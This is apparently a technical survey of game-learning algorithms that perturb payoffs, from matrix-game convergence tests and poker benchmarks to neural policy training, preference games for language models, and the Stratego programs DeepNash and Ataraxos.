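Abe and colleagues also compared their method with optimistic gradient steps from 100 random starting points, in the same game and in a five-action game with many equilibria. All methods used a step size of 0.01, and the penalties had strength 1. Asymmetric perturbation converged faster than the optimistic method, while penalties on both players again led to a point far from equilibrium.

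The size of this advantage depends on the step size. Near the equilibrium of the biased rock-paper-scissors game, the players behave as they would in the xy game with a coupling of ν = 5/√3 ≈ 2.89. In the long run, each asymmetric step of size h multiplies the distance to the resting point by √(1 − hμ), and each optimistic step multiplies it by √((1 + √(1 − 4h²ν²))/2). When h is small, each step shrinks the distance by a fraction proportional to h with the perturbation and to h² with the optimistic method, so small steps favour the perturbation.

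| Step size h | Steps to halve the distance, asymmetric (μ = 1) | Steps to halve the distance, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 138 | 1,660 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 14 |

At the step size Abe and colleagues chose, the perturbed method is about 12 times faster than the optimistic method. At a step size of 0.1 the two are about equally fast, and at 0.17 the optimistic method halves the distance to equilibrium in fewer than three steps. The comparison shows that the perturbed method works well with small steps, but not that it beats a well-tuned optimistic method when feedback is exact.

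They also varied the strength from 0.01 to 4 at the same step size. Weak penalties still led to an equilibrium, but more slowly. The theorem allows steps of at most μ/(μ² + 11) in this game, which is 0.0009 at μ = 0.01 and 0.009 at μ = 0.1. These runs therefore used larger steps than the theorem covers.

### Moving anchors with exact and noisy gradients

Abe and colleagues tested APMD, which periodically moves its anchor, in simulations of three-player zero-sum polymatrix games. In one test, every pair played a biased rock-paper-scissors game. In the others, each player had 10 or 50 actions, and each pair's payoffs were random between −1 and 1. They compared three versions of APMD against multiplicative weights and its optimistic variant, using the gap function averaged over 100 instances.

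All three versions of APMD reached a smaller gap than both comparison methods in every game. The version with quadratic penalties and quadratic limits on movement was the fastest. The ranking was the same with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each gradient component, although APMD's step size had to be reduced from 0.1 to 0.01.

With exact feedback, the default step size and perturbation strength were both 0.1. At that strength, the convergence theorem allows a step size of 0.1 only if the Lipschitz constant L is below about 0.5, but L is typically above 3 in games with random payoffs and ten actions. So the method also works well with larger step sizes than the theorem allows.

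This comparison has a weakness, because both rivals update by multiplying probabilities and the fastest version of APMD takes projected gradient steps. Some of its lead may come from that difference and not from the perturbation. Abe and colleagues removed it when they tested GABP, the method that also pulls the anchor towards the starting strategy. Its rivals were the quadratic version of APMD, optimistic gradient and accelerated optimistic gradient. They tuned every method for its best performance and used two kinds of game:

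- Fifty two-player zero-sum games with 50 actions per player and random payoffs between −1 and 1.
- A concave-convex game that is hard for gradient methods, in which each player picks 100 numbers between −200 and 200. They ran it with 10 random seeds.

| Game | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients (standard deviation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 50 actions | GABP almost as good as the others | GABP best, but only slightly ahead of APMD |
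| Hard concave-convex game | GABP level with accelerated optimistic gradient | GABP clearly ahead of the others |

These results fit the theory well. With exact gradients, GABP and accelerated optimistic gradient both have a rate of 1/T, up to logarithms, and neither clearly beats the other. APMD and optimistic gradient have slower rates that are similar to each other. In the hard game, their regret curves overlapped completely, and GABP had lower dynamic regret than both.

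The small margin over APMD in the noisy random games is also roughly consistent with the bounds. The rates T^(−1/7) and T^(−1/10) differ by a factor of only 1.5 after 10,000 steps if the constants are equal. Against an opponent who plays 50 actions uniformly, the payoffs of a player's own actions have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the noise in a single gradient was larger than the differences the player needed to detect.

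Simulations of payoff-only learning have to be much longer. With the example schedule of Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, the penalty strength is still 0.78 after 900 steps, and each player's actions still have a standard deviation of 0.28. A 900-step run in the xy game, where the penalty does not shift the equilibrium, would therefore test learning under a strong penalty and show almost nothing about what happens as the penalty vanishes.

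### Magnetic mirror descent at a fixed temperature

The linear rate for magnetic mirror descent is easier to test, because the step size limit is explicit. Sokota and colleagues built four matrix games from positions in a two-player variant of the board game Diplomacy. Three had between 35 and 50 actions per player, and the other had four. They calculated the quantal response equilibria separately with a Newton method, then ran each learning rule with the largest step size allowed by the theorem for that rule.

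Magnetic mirror descent converged at a linear rate, faster at higher temperatures, as the theorem predicts. It also needed fewer gradient evaluations than the two methods of Cen and colleagues, even though their guarantees are better at temperatures below about 0.3. All three methods converged faster with larger steps than the theorems allow.

Sokota and colleagues then replaced the exact payoffs with estimates from single sampled actions. None of the three methods had a guarantee for this case, but all approached the perturbed equilibrium. Over 30 runs, magnetic mirror descent compared well with the others at temperatures from 0.05 to 0.2. At 0.5 the optimistic method did best, except in the smallest game. They did little tuning and thought all three methods could probably do better.

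The sequential tests used four games:

- Kuhn poker, with three cards.
- Leduc poker, with six cards.
- Liar's dice, in which players bid on dice they have rolled in secret, here with four-sided dice.
- Abrupt dark hex on a 2×2 board, in which players try to connect opposite sides without seeing each other's stones.

With sequence-form strategies, the method converged linearly in all four games. The Gambit software could not calculate the equilibrium for comparison in the two largest, liar's dice and Leduc poker, so the simulations used the summed exploitability in the perturbed game as the measure instead.

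They also applied the update separately at each decision point, as is usual in reinforcement learning, though the theorem does not cover this case. With a step size of one tenth of the temperature, the update converged to the agent quantal response equilibrium in all four games at every temperature tested. The distance to the equilibrium did not fall at every step, but over long runs the decline was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale.

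### Comparison with counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method in poker programs, has no step size or temperature to tune, and its average strategy converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The same is true of CFR⁺, a variant that resets an accumulated regret to zero whenever it would become negative.

Sokota and colleagues compared CFR and CFR⁺ with magnetic mirror descent in four sequential games. To reach a Nash equilibrium instead of a perturbed one, they either lowered the temperature over time or let the magnet trail behind the current strategy. CFR⁺ performed best. The last iterates of both versions of magnetic mirror descent did about as well as CFR's average strategy, or better.

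Sokota and colleagues used different settings for different games when they lowered the temperature. They also tested a version that weights each step by the probability of reaching the decision point. In each pair in the table, the first number is the step size and the second is the temperature. Both are divided by √t at step t.

| Game | Positions where a player acts | Unweighted | Weighted by reach probability | Sampled play |
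|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 54 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0.1, 50 |
| 2×2 dark hex | 471 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.35, 50 |
| Liar's dice | 8,176 | 2, 1 | 100, 2 | 2, 200 |
| Leduc poker | 9,300 | 1, 5 | 500, 10 | 1, 300 |

The unweighted version needed only small adjustments across games, but the weighted version's step size varied by a factor of 500, because reach probabilities are tiny deep in a large game. The trailing magnet used a temperature of 1, a step size of 0.1 and the same trailing speed in all four games, and it sometimes converged much faster than the version with a falling temperature. For someone solving a new game, these fixed settings are a better sign than a low final exploitability, because they leave less to tune.

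The advantage of CFR was clearer when the programs learned from sampled play. The standard sampling version of CFR generally beat magnetic mirror descent over 30 runs. Sokota and colleagues warned that the comparison was not fair to their method. The CFR program mixed random exploration into its choices, which kept its payoff estimates bounded. Their program sampled only from the current strategy, so the estimates could become very large for rare actions. They thought the same exploration would help magnetic mirror descent, but did not test it.

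In Leduc poker, the best exploitability of Perolat and colleagues' regularised method was about 0.08 after 200,000 iterations. Magnetic mirror descent reached the same level in fewer than 1,000. Both methods perturb the payoffs, so the more than 200-fold difference in iterations must come from other choices, such as the step size and the update rule.

Another test in Leduc poker applied a quadratic penalty to the logits, the numbers that become probabilities after exponentiating and rescaling. The theorem does not cover this case, but the method still converged, apparently more slowly than with the entropy penalty.

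### Asymmetric perturbation in sequential games

Abe and colleagues tested asymmetric perturbation in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, liar's dice and two versions of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. They weighted the quadratic penalty by reach probabilities, a variant for which they had no convergence proof. Since their method needs one run per player, they gave each run half of the total strategy updates.

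In all five games, the method converged about as fast as the best alternative or faster. The alternatives were multiplicative weights, gradient steps and the optimistic versions of both. The method converged to the equilibrium, while the version with penalties on both players stopped near it.

Abe and colleagues tuned every method separately for each game. The table gives the penalty strengths they chose.

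| Game | Only one player penalised | Both players penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Liar's dice | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Goofspiel, five cards | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The best strength for the asymmetric method varied by a factor of 500 between games, and by a factor of 50 between two versions of Goofspiel that differ by a single card. The method's step size was 0.1 in every game. In the xy game, this step size would halve the distance to equilibrium in about 280 steps at a strength of 0.05, but in about 139,000 steps at 0.0001. In Leduc poker, the strength may have to be very low to leave the strategy unchanged. The tests did not use the version of the method that finds a suitable strength by repeated halving, so they do not show how much computation that search would take.

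The optimistic methods also had a tuned step size of 0.1 in all five games, the largest used by any method in the study. If Abe and colleagues tried nothing larger, larger steps might have closed some of the gap, since the optimistic methods gain more from large steps.

They kept the same settings for a comparison with CFR, CFR⁺ and two newer variants that give less weight to early rounds. The last iterate of the asymmetric method had a lower summed exploitability than the averages of all four in most of the games, with Leduc poker as the exception. Sokota and colleagues had found CFR⁺ strongest in their tests, two of which used the same poker games. The two studies used different perturbed methods, and only the CFR programs ran without being tuned for each game.

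## Training neural networks with perturbed payoffs

In large games, a neural network, usually called the policy, replaces the table of probabilities. It takes in what the player knows and outputs a probability for every action. Training changes the network's weights rather than the probabilities directly, and it estimates payoffs from sampled games. The convergence rates for perturbed games do not cover this case, but the most successful training methods use the same two penalties as magnetic mirror descent, one on distance from an anchor and one on distance from the current policy.

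### The penalty as a term in the loss

A policy-gradient method plays games with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much more the action earns than the policy earns on average from the same position. It then changes the weights so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard method of this kind, minimises

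loss = −(clipped advantage) + c × (error in predicted payoffs) − μ × (entropy),

with each part averaged over the sampled positions. The middle part trains the network to predict payoffs, which it needs for estimating advantages. In the first part, PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio beyond a limit such as 0.9 or 1.1. The last part is the entropy bonus. For an anchor that is not uniform, a penalty of μ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policy and anchor takes its place.

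*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) matches the parts of a policy gradient method to the terms of magnetic mirror descent. The advantage term raises the expected payoff, the entropy bonus penalizes moving away from a uniform anchor, and clipping limits the size of each update.

The loss only loosely matches magnetic mirror descent. Clipping does not penalize small policy changes, and several updates on the same batch can still push the policy past the clipping limit. The loss also applies the entropy bonus separately at each decision point, which the theorem for magnetic mirror descent does not cover. Kubicek and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Fivos Kalogiannis and Gabriele Farina that convergence guarantees also hold for separate probabilities at each decision point. The network's shared weights are a further difficulty.

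### Exploitability in games with millions of information states

An information state is everything that a player knows at one decision point. Researchers have often tested network training on Leduc poker, which has only 936 information states, because exact exploitability was too hard to compute in larger games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote faster code to compute it for the five games in the table. The code takes about 30 to 90 seconds per strategy profile and uses the sequence form, which is roughly 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree.

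| Game | Information states | First player's payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 |
| Dark hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |

In the four board games, the players cannot see each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn in the abrupt versions and chooses again in the others.

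Many researchers had dismissed plain policy gradients for such games because learning without a penalty tends to cycle. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the earlier tests had used poor settings, so they compared seven algorithms.

| Algorithm | Approach | Result across the five games |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Entropy bonus and clipping | Among the best |
| Phasic policy gradient | PPO with extra training phases for predicted payoffs | Among the best |
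| Magnetic mirror descent | PPO with an added penalty on divergence from the current policy | Among the best |
| R-NaD | Divergence penalty on payoffs, with an anchor that moves at intervals | Matched the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Best responses to the average of past policies | Matched the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Best responses to an equilibrium among past policies | Mostly poor |
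| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation with networks | Poor in every game |

For each game and algorithm, they drew 50 random settings, multiplying most default values by a power of two between 1/8 and 8. They trained each setting for 10 million steps with three random seeds. They then retrained the five settings with the lowest average exploitability, using ten fresh seeds each, so that lucky runs in the search could not bias the final figures. The search took 5,250 runs and the evaluation 1,750.

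None of the other four algorithms outperformed the three generic policy gradients, which performed about equally well. Head-to-head matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking. PSRO did worst, with a final exploitability of about 0.99 or higher in all four board games at the median setting. Exploitability here is averaged over the two players, and a value of 1 means that a best-responding opponent always wins. Allowing 20 times as many training games for each best response did not help. Some PSRO runs did find an equilibrium in dark hex, where the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins.

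Even the best networks stayed far from equilibrium. Magnetic mirror descent reached an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. In all four board games, the best programs that store the strategy as a table got below 0.001 in 512 iterations. The networks' task is different because they visit only a small part of the game and must generalise to the rest.

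### How far to trust the ranking

Rudolph and colleagues say that their experiments do not prove their hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble one another. They tested only one algorithm from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Good settings for the rival algorithms may lie outside the range they searched. In preliminary tests, all the algorithms were still improving after 10 million steps.

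The search for the policy gradients also started from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which Sokota and colleagues had already found to work, whereas the search for R-NaD started from the defaults of a software library. R-NaD, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, is the neural-network form of the moving anchor of Perolat and colleagues. Its default interval between anchor updates was 50,000. If that number counts training updates on 256 samples each, and training uses each sample only once, a run of 10 million steps ends before the anchor first moves. The anchor could then have moved only in runs that drew a shorter interval or smaller batches, and the comparison would be weak evidence about how moving anchors perform in longer training.

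The entropy coefficient had a large effect. The policy gradient methods did best on average with values between 0.05 and 0.2, while seven popular software libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. These low defaults may explain why PPO looked weak in earlier studies.

The coefficient is not exactly the perturbation strength, because Rudolph and colleagues rescaled the advantages in each batch, a common option. If the rescaled advantages have a standard deviation of 1, a coefficient c acts as a perturbation of strength c times the original standard deviation. Suppose the original standard deviation was 0.5 in a game where players win or lose 1. With c = 0.1 the strength is 0.05, and an action that earns 0.1 less than another settles at e⁻², or 14 percent, of the other's probability. With c = 0.01 the strength is 0.005 and the ratio falls to e⁻²⁰, about two in a billion, so the policy randomises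 only between actions with almost exactly equal payoffs.

A smaller study, Patwa's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), found the same pattern with PPO in a four-player card game where each player tries to get rid of all their cards. Without an entropy bonus, the policy often chose its top action with a probability above 90 percent, even at the opening. The trained player faced three copies of a rule-based opponent, so an equal player would win 25 percent of games. It won 37.1 percent with no bonus, 43.5 percent with an entropy coefficient of 0.05 and 39.7 percent with 0.10. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 games, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points, not counting variation between runs. The gap between 0.05 and 0.10 may therefore be due to chance. Win rates against a fixed opponent also do not measure exploitability.

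### A uniform anchor and dominated actions

An entropy bonus rewards randomising over all actions, including useless ones. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, argue that this wastes much of the bonus's effect in large games, where most sequences of actions are bad. Their anchor is a second copy of the network, whose weights move a small fraction τ of the way towards the policy's current weights after each training pass. Once the policy stops playing a bad action, the anchor gradually stops playing it too, so the penalty for differing from the anchor never has to weaken.

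Sokota and colleagues had tested a trailing anchor in small games by averaging the logarithms of probabilities. Averaging a network's weights is not equivalent, and existing proofs do not cover it. EMAgnet's penalty also reverses the usual order of the divergence, using KL(anchor, policy). This penalty becomes very large when the policy stops playing an action that the anchor still plays, which discourages sudden collapse to a single action.

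Maidment and colleagues compared this method with PPO with an entropy bonus that weakened on one of two schedules. They used biased rock-paper-scissors, Goofspiel with four cards and Kuhn poker, each in three versions. In the forfeit version, every decision has an extra action that pays 1 less than the worst normal outcome. In the grid version, a player chooses an action by walking to a square on a small grid, and forfeits if time runs out first. In grid rock-paper-scissors, each square is four steps away and the player has four moves, each of which can be a step in one of four directions or a pause. At most 6 of the 625 move sequences reach any one square, so a player who moves at random forfeits at least 97 percent of the time.

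The search for each method and game covered 700 settings with three seeds each, and the best setting was then run with 24 seeds. The table shows the mean exploitability, averaged over the two players.

| Game | Uniform anchor, linear schedule | Uniform anchor, power-law schedule | Trailing anchor, final policy | Trailing anchor, the anchor itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
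| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Forfeit rock-paper-scissors | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Forfeit Goofspiel | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Forfeit Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Grid rock-paper-scissors | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Grid Goofspiel | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Grid Kuhn poker | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

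The trailing anchor or the policy trained with it had the lowest exploitability by a significant margin in every game except ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

The forfeit games give only weak support to the explanation about dominated actions. With a uniform anchor, exploitability in Goofspiel and Kuhn poker was about the same with the forfeit action as without it, and the trailing anchor already did better than the uniform anchor in the original games. In theory, a dominated action should also have only a small effect on the resting point. At μ = 0.2, if an action's payoff is always at least 1 lower than another's, its probability in the perturbed equilibrium is at most 0.7 percent of the other's.

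The grid games support the explanation better. While the entropy bonus is strong, the policy moves almost at random and forfeits. By the time the bonus is weak enough for the policy to reach the squares, it is too weak to keep the policy mixing between them. In grid rock-paper-scissors, policies trained with a uniform anchor settled near a single action, while those trained with a trailing anchor kept cycling close to the equilibrium.

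The tests compared the method only with uniform anchors, not with R-NaD, whose anchor also adapts but moves in discrete steps. No network found the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, a game with three actions.

### Fixed and moving anchors compared directly

*NashDreamer* directly compares R-NaD with magnetic mirror descent, which used a fixed uniform anchor. Each method ran both on its own and inside a world model, a learned simulation of the game where the policy can practise without playing real games. The largest tests used Goofspiel with 13 cards and Battleship on a 5×5 board. These games are too big to compute exploitability exactly, so *NashDreamer* estimates it by training ten PPO opponents against each player's frozen policy and keeping the best result. The sum over both players is a lower bound on the summed exploitability. The table gives means over ten training seeds.

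| Method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with a world model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| R-NaD | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| R-NaD with a world model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

R-NaD did clearly better than magnetic mirror descent in Goofspiel and somewhat worse in Battleship. During the last third of training in Goofspiel, R-NaD's figure fell from 0.45 to 0.36, while magnetic mirror descent's barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.73. A fixed perturbation would make the figure level off in this way, although it might have levelled off lower with a weaker entropy bonus. The magnetic mirror descent runs used the same generic settings in every game, and R-NaD's results varied widely between seeds.

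The world model helped most in phantom tic-tac-toe, where R-NaD needed about a quarter as many real games to reach the same exploitability. In Leduc poker, the standard version made learning worse because the world model did not distinguish between the possible deals of the cards, so training inside it meant learning a game with the wrong rules.

A moving anchor can do harm when the game that the program solves differs from the real one. Kubicek and colleagues tested this in one-shot games, starting from strategies close to equilibrium, with an exploitability below 0.02. During further training, their program assumed that the opponent had played the original strategy. The best strategy under that assumption is a best response, which a real opponent can exploit. The trained strategy stayed near equilibrium with a fixed anchor but gradually converged to the best response with a moving one.

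### Board games without hidden information

In games such as Go, both players see everything, so an optimal player never needs to randomise. The penalties can still steady the training. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, use both an entropy bonus of strength α and a penalty on divergence from the current policy π of strength β. If Q(a) is the predicted payoff of action a, the new policy is

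π′(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + β ln π(a))/(α + β)).

This is magnetic mirror descent with a uniform anchor, perturbation strength α and step size 1/β. For two-player zero-sum matrix games with payoff matrix R, Ota and colleagues prove that the update converges at a linear rate, from any start close enough to the perturbed equilibrium, if α(α + 2β) exceeds ‖R‖²/4, where ‖R‖ is the largest singular value of R. In matching pennies ‖R‖ is 2, so the condition is α(α + 2β) > 1. A direct calculation confirms this, since each update near uniform play multiplies the distance to equilibrium by √(β² + 1)/(α + β), which is below 1 exactly when the condition holds. At α = 0.1, β must exceed 4.95. The theorem of Sokota and colleagues requires a β of at least 10 but guarantees convergence from any start.

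Ota and colleagues used α = 0.03 and β = 0.1 in their experiments. With these values, learning would cycle in matching pennies, but it doesn't in board games because the players take turns and see every move. Once the policy has settled in the final positions, each position just before them is an ordinary choice between known payoffs, so the policy can settle there too, and so on back to the opening. Ota and colleagues use this argument to prove convergence to the perturbed equilibrium for such games of limited length.

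The experiments covered Animal Shogi, a small chess variant called Gardner Chess, 9×9 Go, Hex and Othello. The perturbed-payoff method reached an average win rate of 50 percent against fixed opponents after 75 million simulated moves, while the strongest competing method, a version of AlphaZero that searches ahead during training, needed 300 million. The gains were largest in Go and Hex, where a player has on average 42 and 91 legal moves and searching takes a lot of computation. In Animal Shogi and Gardner Chess, which have fewer than ten legal moves on average, the methods were about equally efficient.

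Removing the entropy bonus lowered performance in all five games. In Animal Shogi the win rate rose to 75 percent and then fell, while the policy became almost deterministic. Without the penalty on movement, the policy changed more abruptly and performance also dropped, by a large amount in 9×9 Go. Ota and colleagues note that they measured efficiency, and that AlphaZero may still be stronger with thousands of processors.

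### Language models in a preference game

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences is to fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and then train the policy to raise that score. A score cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a preference model P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. This gives the game between two policies that Nan and colleagues study, but without the divergence penalty, so each policy's payoff is the probability that its response is preferred. The payoffs always sum to 1, so the game is monotone. No other policy wins more than half the time against an equilibrium policy.

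Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three groups of people. One group prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and the last prefers 3 to 2. Everyone is otherwise indifferent. With groups of equal size, each response beats one rival with probability 2/3 and loses to the other with the same probability, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the equilibrium gives each response probability 1/3. If the first group's share is 1/3 − ε, for a small positive ε, and the others' shares are 1/3 + ε/2 each, the equilibrium shifts only slightly, to 1/3 + ε/2 for responses 1 and 2 and 1/3 − ε for response 3. A reward model would give response 1 the highest score, and training would make the policy always choose it. If the first group were slightly larger than the others, the policy would always choose response 2.

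The game that Munos and colleagues solve includes a divergence penalty, whose anchor is the reference model from which training starts. With penalty strength μ, the unique equilibrium policy π satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π)/μ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. This is the logit formula with a non-uniform anchor. Suppose that the reference model in the example gives the three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and that the groups are equal. At μ = 0.1 the equilibrium is about (0.63, 0.30, 0.07). At μ = 0.01 it is (0.34, 0.37, 0.29), already close to equal shares.

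The Nash-MD algorithm trains the policy against responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, which averages the logarithms of their probabilities. When strategies are tables of probabilities, the last iterate converges to the perturbed equilibrium, which avoids storing many copies of a very large network for averaging. A variant, Nash-EMA, uses a moving average of past weights as the opponent, much as EMAgnet uses one as the anchor.

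*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same scheme to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Its loss is the negative win rate against the current policy plus two penalties, one for divergence from the reference model and one for divergence from the current policy. Several algorithms from 2024 and 2025 are designed to find the same perturbed equilibrium using extragradient steps or other update rules.

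### Why the penalty stays in preference games

For a board game, researchers usually want the equilibrium of the original game and treat the shift as an error. In preference training, the perturbed equilibrium is the goal, so the anchor stays fixed and the penalty does not fade. Part of the reason is that the reference model, which serves as the anchor, already writes fluent text, while a uniform distribution over all possible texts is almost entirely nonsense. Since win probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the equilibrium formula can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^(1/μ), which is about 22,000 at μ = 0.1. A string of random words with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ under the reference model therefore remains practically impossible, even if the preference model mistakenly rates it highly.

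Such mistakes are likely because the payoffs are estimates. The rules of Goofspiel determine its payoffs exactly, but a preference model learns from a limited number of human judgements. Removing the shift would lead to an exact equilibrium of the wrong game, similar to the problem Kubicek and colleagues found with moving anchors. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy can come to favour responses whose advantage is no larger than the noise in the data. A small change in the preferences could then reverse the ranking.

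Ahmed and colleagues address this by adding an adversary that chooses the least favourable preferences within a fixed divergence ρ of the estimated ones. The game may then no longer be monotone, because the adversary and the opposing policy can reinforce each other. To make the game solvable again, they penalize the adversary, with weight γ, for changing the preferences. Their proof requires μγ ≥ 1/4, where μ is the strength of the penalty on the policies, so a weaker policy penalty requires a larger γ. The resulting error in the worst-case value can be as large as ρ times the smallest γ allowed, or ρ/(4μ). At μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, this is 0.025, and halving μ doubles it.

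In tests with small tables of responses, the method had a better worst case than Nash-MD on every prompt. In a summarisation task, language models acting as judges preferred the method's output in five of six configurations. The convergence proof covers only the average iterate, whose error is of order 1/√T.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales et al., 2026) derives a similar condition after replacing the average win rate with a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst tenth of comparisons. With this measure, the cross effects between the players no longer cancel completely. The strong-monotonicity constant falls from μ to μ − 2λ, where λ is the largest remaining effect, so the penalty must be stronger than 2λ to guarantee a linear rate. In the paper's experiments, the new measure improved safety ratings without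 a statistically significant fall in the overall win rate.

The reference model can also restrict learning. In online direct preference optimisation, a widely used approach, the policy produces pairs of responses, people or a model choose the better one in each pair, and training makes that response more likely. If the reference model almost never produces an excellent response, the policy may never generate it for comparison. Nan and colleagues prove that when μ is small, this approach can fail to find such a response for exponentially many rounds.

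## Evidence from people, in matches and in the laboratory

Researchers have tested programs trained with perturbed payoffs by matching them against strong human players in games too large to compute exploitability. They have also run laboratory experiments to test whether people play perturbed equilibria.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each of two players secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board and then tries to capture the other's flag. A player sees where the opponent's pieces stand but learns their ranks only in battle. The game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, compared with 10¹⁶⁴ for no-limit Texas hold'em poker. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash to play Stratego.

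DeepNash uses R-NaD, the method with a moving anchor, and shifts the penalty smoothly from the old anchor to the new one at each update. The trained network made occasional blunders because it gives every legal move a positive probability. Perolat and colleagues removed most of these blunders by setting very small probabilities to zero, both in the final phase of training and during play.

In April 2022, DeepNash played 50 ranked games over two weeks on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42, which placed it third in the site's 2022 and all-time rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that the opponents were far below the top human level. Most Stratego players had left Gravon by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know that they faced a program with a fixed strategy,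 so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it.

### How Ataraxos weakens its penalty

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger Stratego program, Ataraxos, which uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. Both networks learn by self-play with a fixed anchor and a penalty that weakens during training.

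The penalty for the network that arranges the pieces is an entropy bonus of strength 0.1/k^0.3 at training iteration k. The penalty for the other network is a divergence of strength 0.05/k^0.3 from an anchor policy, which picks a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random.

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so a difference of 0.01 in value between two moves is half a percentage point in win rate. Suppose two moves differ by this much and the anchor plays both equally often. At the initial strength of 0.05, the worse move would end up being played 82 percent as often as the better one. By the end of training, after about 42,000 iterations, the strength was about 0.002, and the worse move would be played less than 1 percent as often.

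The size of the policy updates shrinks along with the penalty strength. Sokota and colleagues call this coordination the core innovation of their training method. It reflects the theorem for magnetic mirror descent, in which the largest step size allowed is proportional to the penalty strength.

In practice the learning rate and the penalty strength don't shrink in proportion. The learning rate of the network that moves the pieces is constant for about 2,300 iterations, then falls as k^−1.1 until it reaches a floor at about iteration 35,000. During that decline it drops by a factor of 20, while the penalty strength drops by a factor of only 2.3. Ratio clipping, a cap on the length of the gradient, and a penalty on divergence from the policy that generated the data also limit each update, so the learning rate is not the same as a step size in mirror descent.

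Sokota and colleagues found that the program's play remained underdeveloped when the penalty faded too slowly. When the penalty faded too fast, the program improved quickly at first, but its policy became almost deterministic, which left it little capacity to keep learning and often made it easy to exploit.

Ataraxos also searches during play. A third network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program simulates 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves. It then uses the simulated payoffs to take one step of magnetic mirror descent at the current position. This step penalizes divergence from the anchor with a weight of 0.002 and divergence from the trained policy with a weight of 0.02.

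### The match record

Sokota and colleagues arranged a 20-game series between the program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If the two had been equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 series. At the 2025 World Championship, visitors then played 40 games against the program and won two.

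Another version, trained for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, played 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players.

| Program | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNash | Players on Gravon, 2022 | 42 | 8 lost or drawn | |
| DeepNash | Players at the 2023 World Championship | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| Ataraxos | Visitors to the 2025 World Championship | 38 | 2 | 0 |
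| Ataraxos for Barrage, no search | Axel Hangg, ranked fourth | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Ataraxos for Barrage, no search | Sébastien Crot, ranked third | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Ataraxos for Barrage, no search | Pim Niemeijer, ranked first | 26 | 21 | 3 |
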